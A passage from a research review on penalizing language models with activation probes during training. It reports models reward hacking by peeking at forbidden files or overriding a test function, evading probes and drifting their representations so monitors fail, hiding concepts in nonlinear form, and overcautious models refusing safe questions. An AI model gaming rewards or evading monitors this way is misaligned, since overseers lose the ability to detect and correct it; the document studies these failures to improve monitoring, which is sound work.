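Without a penalty, the share of attempts with peeking rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty based on a random direction in the activations made no difference. Penalties based on each of the three readers suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98% by the end. These are averages over three runs per method.

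The effect on the original probe varied more between methods. The researchers fed each trained model held-out texts written by the original model. With an attached score, the probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on peeking and on permitted calls, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150. Guessing would give 0.50. With the other methods, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Probes refitted to the changed models reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

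The original probe lost about a tenth of its accuracy even without gradients through the score. But the loss was similar with the frozen reader, whose readings can't change when the trained model's activations do. This is good evidence that most of the loss was a by-product of learning the task under any penalty, and that reading the live activations added little to it.

The directions of the refitted probes support this. The refitted probe pointed about 58 degrees away from the original when the score was attached, and 41 to 49 degrees away in the other trained models. The concept's direction therefore moved considerably under every method, though the original probe remained useful when the score was detached.

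The change in behavior carried over to chess. Fel and colleagues gave the trained models puzzles along with a forbidden file that contained the best move. The original model peeked in 30% of the puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After Countdown training without a penalty, it peeked in 99%. The models trained with a penalty peeked in at most 0.4%. They solved 48% to 60% honestly when trained with a live reader and 71% with a frozen one. None of them had trained on chess, so the training had taught them something more general than avoiding one particular file.

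### Harmful requests

In their second set of experiments, Fel and colleagues used the probe score as the whole reward. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct modified not to refuse requests. A separate term kept each model close to a teacher model's predictions. They ran each setting only once, so small differences mean little.

One study compared an existing method, which lowers an attached score and refits the probe after every update, with detached rewards based on a difference of means. On a standard set of harmful requests, a grader rated the harmfulness of the original models' answers at 0.70 and 0.71 out of 1. The attached method lowered this to 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama, while the frozen difference-of-means reader lowered it to 0.01 for both. These figures come from the best versions that stayed useful and still answered most safe questions.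 However, the models trained with the frozen reader refused 14% to 20% of the safe questions, compared with 2% to 10% under the attached method.

To test the original probe, the researchers used AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful answer above a random safe one. A probe that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. In runs of 50 updates:

- Without a penalty for harm, the original probe's AUROC was 0.87.
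- With gradients through the score, it fell to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not the researchers kept refitting the probe used in training.
- When the same probe supplied only a reward, it stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

Refitted probes again recovered the concept, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 even after training through the score.

A fixed, attached probe was also bad at reducing harmfulness, which stalled between 0.53 and 0.62 although the original probe had become much less reliable. Training had changed the probe's reading far more than the answers. Refitting the probe after every update lowered harmfulness to between 0.05 and 0.07 by update 50, but by then the models answered at most about half of the safe questions.

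These methods differ in more than their gradients, so Fel and colleagues isolated the gradients' effect. They started with a penalty that a frozen model computed from the text, then added an attached penalty from the original probe. Adding it lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74, so gradients through the score were enough to damage the probe.

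Longer training made the damage worse. After 400 updates with an attached score on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A refitted probe still reached at least 0.83. Training also made the activations larger, and for some tokens they exceeded the cutoff above which the researchers excluded tokens from training. The penalty no longer applied to those tokens, so the average penalty could fall without any improvement in the answers.

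The frozen reader kept the original probe working in long runs, with an AUROC of 0.85 after 400 updates on Mistral and 0.86 after 1,000 on Llama. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01. But these runs ended in moral lectures. Answers to harmful requests grew to the maximum length of 256 tokens, and some were just strings of refusals. Mistral's response to a request for a defamatory article was a disclaimer that it was not a lawyer and a condemnation of illegal activity. The two models answered only 40% and 58% of safe questions.

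So a probe can work even when the model is badly trained. Fel and colleagues also warn that longer training can degrade the original probe even when the reader is frozen, so the short runs don't establish what would happen in full-scale training.

### A loophole in a coding test

Wong and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to solve programming problems, with ten runs per setting and 400 updates per run. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests will check the solution. If the model writes its own function with that name, its version replaces the real one, so any answer can pass. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning reward through a flaw in the task. Passing the tests earns 3 points, and code that compiles earns another 0.5.

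The main probe was a small neural network that combines information from all the tokens of an answer. It was trained on examples of deception unrelated to coding and applied to layer 22 of the live model. On coding answers, it flagged 51% of hacks and 9.6% of honest answers. Each flag reduced the model's reward by 3 points, with no gradient through the probe's score, but most runs still ended in hacking.

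Hacking had a higher expected reward than honest work from the start. An undetected hack earns 3.5 points, so with a 51% chance of a 3-point penalty, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.51 × 3 = 1.97 on average. Wong and colleagues found that the model solved about 35% of problems honestly around the time that hacking took off. At that rate, honest work earns an average of 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55, or 1.26 after subtracting penalties for false alarms. The probe would have to catch about 75% of hacks for honest work to earn more.

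The researchers also tested artificial monitors that gave the correct verdict except for random errors. One that was right 90% of the time would make a hack worth only 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. With one that was right 70% of the time, a hack would be worth 0.75 points more than an honest attempt, slightly above the real probe's gap of 0.71. Yet even this monitor suppressed hacking at least as well as the real probe. A model can learn which hacks a probe tends to miss, which it can't do when the errors are random. A probe's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

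### First the text, then the activations

To separate semantic evasion from representation drift, Wong and colleagues ran the probe on the trained and original models as each read the same text. They measured drift as the trained model's score minus the original model's.

In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first. The model found hacks that the probe already misjudged, and these became common before the texts' scores began to drift. Checking only at the end of training would show both effects but not their order. The scores drifted by an average of −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). Wong and colleagues note that this drift contradicts earlier work, which had not found an ordinary penalty enough to cause it.

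A more specialized probe did not reliably prevent drift. The researchers trained one on hacks from three earlier runs without a penalty. They repeated those runs with the same random seeds, which mainly fix the order of the training problems, but added a penalty based on the new probe. The repeated runs showed no hacking or drift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe also suppressed hacking, but drift averaged −0.32. The result without drift has little practical use, because a developer would rarely want to let a model fully learn to hack and then repeat the identical run.

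Larger penalties were weakly associated with more drift. Wong and colleagues measured penalty size by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 updates by the average of the other rewards. This ratio had a correlation of −0.24 with the drift score, so it accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Larger penalties were much more strongly associated with less hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. Lowering the penalty to protect the probe may therefore allow more hacking.

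Very large penalties also led some models to write short programs that compiled but did nothing useful, such as one that returned its input unchanged, instead of trying to solve the problems. This happened in 40% of runs with the largest penalty proportional to the probe score. Among the runs that used a probe and collapsed in this way, the average drift was −0.62.

Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalizing them, eliminated the drift. A penalty pushes the model away from a flagged answer, while a dropped answer has no influence on that part of the update. But the model still learned to hack with answers that the probe missed. Even a perfect detector failed in four of ten runs. It removed only successful hacks, so the model could still earn reward for replacing the test function in an answer that also solved the problem correctly. Fel and colleagues found something similar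 on Countdown, where dropping attempts that involved peeking kept the model from learning to peek in only one of three runs.

These runs suggest that the drift is not merely a by-product of learning to hack, since it did not appear in the runs that dropped flagged answers and still ended in hacking. Drift also occurred without hacking, both with the specialized probe on new seeds and in one run with a very sensitive version of the main probe. That version initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them false alarms. By the end it flagged almost none, and the average drift was −0.2. On a separate set of hacks, the probe then caught 48%, down from 89% before training, a decline that the model's answers would not have revealed.

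The drift was also strongest at layer 22, where the penalty applied, and weaker at layer 18. Probes for the same concept showed no drop at layers 9, 27 and 35, so the model's representation of deception is unlikely to have changed throughout the network. The penalty probably caused much of the drift, even though the gradient contained no term for it.

### Why the results differ

Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

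| | Countdown | Harmful requests | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| Runs per setting | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Type of reader | One direction in the activations | One direction in the activations | Small neural network |
| Examples used to build the reader | Forbidden and allowed tool calls, or cheating on software tasks | Harmful and safe answers | Deception unrelated to coding |
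| Updates | 150 | 50 in the main comparison | 400 |
| Honest success | Easy after noticing the pattern | Refusing is always possible | 20% at the start |
| Measure of change | Accuracy of the original probe | Ranking by the original probe | Change in the average score |

Part of the disagreement may come from the last row. Suppose hacks score 0.8 and honest answers 0.5, and training lowers both by 0.24. The probe still ranks every hack above every honest answer, so its AUROC is unchanged, but a measure of drift would show a large change. But in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, the very sensitive probe also missed many more hacks after training, so the choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement.

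The number of updates is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because Countdown used 512 attempts per update, or 76,800 in total, compared with 102,400 in the coding runs. The harmfulness comparison was much shorter, so its result is weaker evidence of what happens under sustained pressure. Wong and colleagues extended their runs on easier problems to 800 updates and found almost no change in the rate of hacking, but this doesn't show whether the drift had also stopped.

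The probe's training data alone doesn't explain the difference either. The specialized coding probe learned from actual hacks on the same kind of problem, yet the scores still drifted with new seeds. The type of probe could still matter, because both coding probes were small neural networks and may have responded to features that were easier to change than a single direction.

How easily the model could succeed honestly looks more important. On Countdown, the model could stop peeking and still earn nearly full reward by using the lowest number in the range. The penalty also shrank as the rewards in a group became more alike, and disappeared when they were equal. The probe therefore exerted less and less pressure as the success rate neared 100%. In the coding task, the model solved only a fifth of the problems at first and each flag still deducted 3 points, so training kept pushing against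 the probe for longer.

A forbidden tool call is also harder to disguise than a faulty test. The model either opens the file or doesn't, but it can replace a test function in many ways and vary the comments around it. The coding task therefore gives training more ways to find text that the probe misjudges, and the drift came after training had found such text.

The results on easier coding problems fit this explanation but don't confirm it, because Wong and colleagues reported the effect on hacking but not on drift. When they raised the initial success rate from 20% to 49%, the share of unpenalized runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 updates later on average.

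A decisive experiment would train the same coding model with the same probe under four conditions: no penalty, a live reader with a detached score, a frozen copy of the original model as the reader, and a penalty of the same size assigned at random. It would include easy and hard problems, with at least ten runs for each combination of condition and difficulty. Every model would be tested throughout training on the same fixed set of hacks and honest answers.

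If drift is only a by-product of learning different behavior, it should be about the same with the live and frozen readers. More drift with the live reader would mean that the changing scores contribute to it. When a hack's score drifts downward, a live reader penalizes the hack less, so training can reinforce the hack and perhaps the change in representation that came with it. A frozen reader prevents this feedback. Comparing easy and hard problems would show whether a better honest option reduces the drift or only delays it.

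## Where the information goes when a probe stops working

A broken probe does limited harm if developers can train a new one, which takes only some labeled examples and a little computation. The harm is much greater if the model still uses the concept but none of the developers' tools can find it.

### Five levels of monitoring

Whether researchers can still read a concept depends on which probes they allow themselves. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish five levels of monitoring, each keeping less of the original probe than the one before.

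| Level | What researchers try | What they keep from the original probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | Everything |
| 2 | A new linear probe | Linear form, layer and model |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe | Layer and model |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | Model |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | Nothing |

Failure at level 1 shows only that one set of probe weights has stopped working. If a new linear probe fails too, probably no weighted sum of the layer's activations tracks the concept, although the information may still be there in another form. Success at level 5 doesn't show that the trained model still represents the concept, because a different model does the reading.

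Success at level 3 can be misleading, because a large enough nonlinear probe may compute the concept from other information in the layer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that such a result can come from the power of the probe instead of the representation. For example, a powerful probe could recognize birds from a layer that merely copied the pixels of a photograph. One safeguard is to run the same probe on a model trained without the penalty and compare the scores.

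### A concept that moves

Fel and colleagues used Waterbirds, a standard test in which an image network classifies birds as landbirds or waterbirds, to study what happens to a blocked concept. In their version, all 2,066 training birds appear on the matching background, so a network can get every training label right from the background alone. The test images show each bird on both land and water. After ordinary training, the DINOv2 network scored 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

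To find how the network represents the background, the researchers showed it 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, and subtracted the average activation for land from the average for water. This gave a direction in the activations. They then penalized the network when its answer depended on that direction. When they applied the penalty at the last layer, accuracy on the worst combination rose to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on the form of the penalty.

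For these results, the researchers recalculated the direction every 100 training steps. When they kept it fixed, the network's representation of the background moved away from the penalized direction. The answer no longer depended on that direction, but the network could represent the background along a new one, where the penalty had no effect.

Proposition 1 explains why this happens. It concerns a small linear network that predicts a number from an unwanted concept x and some other features. An encoder turns the input into activations, a block removes the direction that represents x, and a final layer with weights w makes the prediction from what is left. Let W_x be the list of numbers that says how strongly the encoder writes x into each activation. During training,

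rate of change of W_x = −(Pw) × E[δ × x].

P removes the blocked direction, so Pw is the part of the final weights that still has an effect. For a squared-error loss, δ is the prediction minus the right answer, and E is an average over the data.

Suppose the network predicted well before the block, and x is unrelated to the other features and has a variance of 1. Just after the block, E[δ × x] equals −β, where β is x's weight in the best possible prediction. The encoder therefore starts to write x along Pw, at a rate proportional to β. This means a concept comes back faster the more useful it is for the task, and doesn't come back if it is useless.

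In an example with two activations, the right answer is 3c + 2x, where c is a legitimate feature. The first activation holds x, the second holds c, and the final weights are (2, 3). Blocking the first activation leaves a prediction of 3c, so the error is −2x and E[δ × x] is −2. Since Pw is (0, 3), the rate of change of W_x is (0, 6). With a step size of 0.01, the second activation becomes c + 0.06x after one step, and the prediction becomes 3c + 0.18x, which recovers 9% of the lost contribution from x.

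The first activation holds x exactly as before, because no gradient passes through the block. The new copy starts growing immediately, because its growth doesn't depend on its current size. It shares the second activation with c, so blocking that activation to remove x will also remove c.

Fel and colleagues extend the result to residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a shared stream of activations. Every block below the barrier then receives the signal to rebuild the concept, so a designer could not stop the rebuilding at any single place.

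If other features partly predict a lost concept, the network can also compensate by relying more on those features. It does this quickly, while it rebuilds the rest of the concept slowly. In a simplified version of the equations where other features explain 90% of the concept's variance, stopping training at the best moment leaves the network with 53% of its original reliance on the concept and about 2% of the loss that the block caused. If the concept were unrelated to the other features, the network would need 86% of its original reliance to reach the same loss. Short training runs can therefore look better than long ones, although the gain is small unless the concept and the other features are closely related.

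A concept that has moved is usually easy to find again. In a test on sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, Fel and colleagues applied a similar penalty while training the language model OLMo 3 on pairs of better and worse answers. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe still separated sycophantic answers from others perfectly.

A change in a concept's direction doesn't always break the original probe. Suppose a concept initially raises one activation by 1 and leaves a second unchanged, and the probe reads only the first. If training changes the representation so that the concept raises both by 1, its direction has turned by 45 degrees, but the probe's reading still rises by 1. This is how the original probes in the Countdown and harmfulness experiments could remain useful even though the concept's direction had turned far.

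A probe can also fail because all the activations shift together. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), Libon and colleagues trained language models to lower a fixed harmfulness probe's score by backpropagating through that score. The activations for harmful and harmless answers moved in the same direction until both were on the probe's "harmless" side. The penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. The two groups were still separate, so a new threshold would have restored much of the probe's usefulness.

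### A concept that disappears

A network can also satisfy a penalty by no longer representing the concept at that layer. Whether it does depends partly on the formula for the penalty.

One of the penalties on Waterbirds multiplies how strongly the answer depends on the background direction by how far the activations extend along it. Training can lower the product by reducing the first factor, so that the network stops using the background, or the second, so that it stops representing the background.

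With DINOv2 and regular updates to the direction, training merged the average activations for land and water images of the same type of bird. In one set of runs, the original direction became almost useless for detecting the background. The AUROC of new linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, so some information remained. But the nonlinear probe was never more than 0.02 better than the linear one, which suggests that training was destroying the information and not just changing its form.

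A penalty containing only the first quantity left the background readable. Fel and colleagues also kept it readable under the product penalty by stopping gradients from flowing through the second quantity. As they let more of that gradient through, the original probe worked normally up to a critical point and then failed abruptly. The network matters too, since ResNet-50, an older design, kept a linearly readable background under the product penalty.

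If the concept has disappeared from the last layer, the probe's failure is harmless in one sense, because the network can't base its answer on information the layer no longer contains. To show that the concept is gone, researchers need a probe at least as powerful as the part of the network that turns the layer into an answer. A failed linear probe isn't enough if that part is nonlinear.

### A concept that only a nonlinear probe can read

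The most worrying outcome is that the network keeps using a concept that every linear probe at the layer misses. For example, let x be the unwanted concept and c a legitimate feature, each independently +1 or −1 with equal odds. The layer stores c and the product xc, but not x itself.

| x | c | xc |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Whether x is +1 or −1, the product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages zero. Letting a linear probe read c as well doesn't help, because c also averages zero in both cases, so any weighted sum of the product and c has the same average for either value of x.

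Multiplying the two stored numbers recovers x every time, because c × xc = c²x = x. They have the same sign when x is +1 and opposite signs when x is −1. The information is in how the numbers vary together, which a linear probe doesn't measure.

Neural networks produce such products easily. Many of them use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit that receives x + c outputs 2 when both are +1 and 0 in the other three cases. That is the same as

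½ × (1 + x + c + xc).

If a designer removes the x term, the product xc is still there. A later layer can use it to work out x again.

Fel and colleagues found this pattern in DINOv2 when they applied LEACE at layer 9. LEACE erases information by editing the activations so that land and water images have the same average, which removes everything a linear probe could use. With the whole network still training, the original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 at that layer and a new linear probe reached 0.59, both close to guessing. Nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Land and water images still differed in how their activations varied together.

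Linear probes worked again within two layers. The later layers had turned the information back into a form that a weighted sum can extract, so a developer who checked only layer 9 with linear probes would have wrongly concluded that the network no longer represented the background. This result shows that the information was in the joint variation of the activations, but it does not show that the network used exactly the product in the table.

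### How often to refit

If a concept moves when its direction is blocked, researchers can find the new direction and block that too. On Waterbirds, this worked when they did it often enough. When they used the product penalty and updated the direction every 50 steps, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 85% to about 95% and stayed there. When they updated it only every 5,000 steps, the network's reliance on the background increased again between updates.

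Fel and colleagues tested whether frequent updates could push a concept into a nonlinear form. They trained a small residual network to predict a yes-or-no answer from an unwanted concept and several legitimate features. Once the network used the concept, they erased the concept's direction and trained for another 6,000 steps, refitting the erasure at regular intervals. The table shows the network's accuracy just after another erasure and the R² of a new linear probe, the share of the concept's variation that the probe can predict.

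| Interval between refits | R² of linear probe | Accuracy after another erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 50 or 100 steps | 0.90 to 0.93 | About 0.50 |
| 10 steps or fewer | At most 0.014 | 0.80 |

The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the concept and 0.652 without it. When refits were 20 or more steps apart, the network rebuilt the concept in a form that a linear probe could read. Erasing it again reduced the network to guessing, because the new copy shared its direction with legitimate features, as x and c do in the second activation of the earlier example.

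With refits every 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe reached an R² of 0.99. The network's accuracy of 0.80 shows that it still used the concept almost fully. Someone relying on the linear probe would have thought the erasure had succeeded.

The interval matters because the two forms grow at different speeds. The linear copy starts to grow at once, as Proposition 1 predicts, but each refit removes it. The product form grows slowly because the earlier layers have to strengthen it and the later layers have to learn to read it, and neither change helps much without the other. But linear erasure does not remove this form, so its gains accumulate across refits.

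The later layers must be nonlinear for this to work. With the ReLU layer above the erasure removed and the erasure refitted every 10 steps, a nonlinear probe could still read the concept with an R² of 0.93, but accuracy fell to 0.50. The final linear layer couldn't use the product, and repeated erasures had removed the legitimate features along with the concept.

A nonlinear probe can succeed even if training has hidden nothing. In a related experiment, such a probe read the concept from untrained networks with an R² of 0.94 to 0.95 after a linear erasure, because randomly chosen ReLU units already produce the necessary products. Training made a later layer use those products.

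A 20-step interval is not safe in general either. The results in the table come from a single run for each interval. In the related experiment, which had five runs and slightly different data, the researchers refitted every 20 steps. A linear probe could still read the concept well until about step 500, with an average R² of 0.89 to 0.98 just before each refit. The network then switched to the nonlinear form, which a check at step 500 would not have predicted, and the linear probe's R² fell to between 0.12 and 0.27.

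### Updating a probe during training

These results suggest a danger for developers who refit a probe after every update to keep it accurate. The evidence from language models is more reassuring so far. Libon and colleagues trained models with gradients through probes, which they updated after every step. The direction the probes read turned by up to about 90 degrees, but new linear probes could still separate harmful from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For honesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

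The researchers also tried replacing the harmfulness probe after each update with one trained from scratch. New linear probes then reached 0.84 to 0.90 at their best layer, although some later layers became harder to read. Fel and colleagues checked whether the information had taken a nonlinear form in their own harmfulness runs, some of which used the same method. A nonlinear probe improved the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without a penalty for harm.

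The small network may have gone further because its task kept rewarding use of the concept, which by Proposition 1 drives the rebuilding. In the harmfulness and honesty runs of Libon and colleagues, training used only the probe penalty and a term that kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones, so a harmful or dishonest answer earned no reward. Those runs were also only 50 and 30 updates long. A long run in which cheating earns reward and the probe changes often would be a harder test, and these runs don't show how it would turn out.

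The experiments that produced all three outcomes also differ from training on a probe-based reward, because they either applied penalties with gradients through the network's activations or erased a direction outright. When the probe's score is used as a reward with no gradient passing through it, the concept's representation may move more slowly or for other reasons. The theory is a better guide to what can happen to a representation under strong pressure than to how often it will happen in reinforcement learning.

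Fel and colleagues don't claim that their list of outcomes is complete. A network could spread a concept over several layers or words, or combine it with more than one other feature. Suppose a layer stores c, another independent feature d, and the product xcd. The product of any two of these numbers averages zero whatever x is, so recovering x requires multiplying all three. A probe designed to find products of pairs would miss x. The researchers also leave open whether their mostly favorable results will hold for the largest models and training runs.

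If a developer keeps updating a linear probe, a good score from the latest version is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped using the concept. A nonlinear probe at the same layer and linear probes at later layers can detect the concept in the forms it took in these experiments. At least some of these probes should stay out of training, in line with Kokotajlo's rule about keeping different measures in reserve.

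The developer can also test behavior by erasing the concept's current direction and measuring how well the model still does the task. In the small network, an accuracy of 0.80 after erasure was a clear sign of hidden use of the concept, because no model could exceed 0.652 without it. For a real task, nobody knows this limit in advance, so a developer would have to estimate it, perhaps by training another model on data that lacks the concept.

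A new probe can also find a concept more easily than the behavior that monitoring is meant to catch. When asked how to make a bomb, one of the models trained by Libon and colleagues gave a recipe for a "bomb" dessert. The answer was harmless, but a new harmfulness probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". New probes may also work only on the kind of example used to fit them. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, a probe fitted to a different set of lies had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterward.

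Refitting a probe also requires correct labels, which are hard to get for sincerity and motives, especially if training has changed how the model behaves when it is insincere. If nobody can tell which new examples are insincere, developers can't fit a reliable replacement probe, even if the information is still present in linear form.
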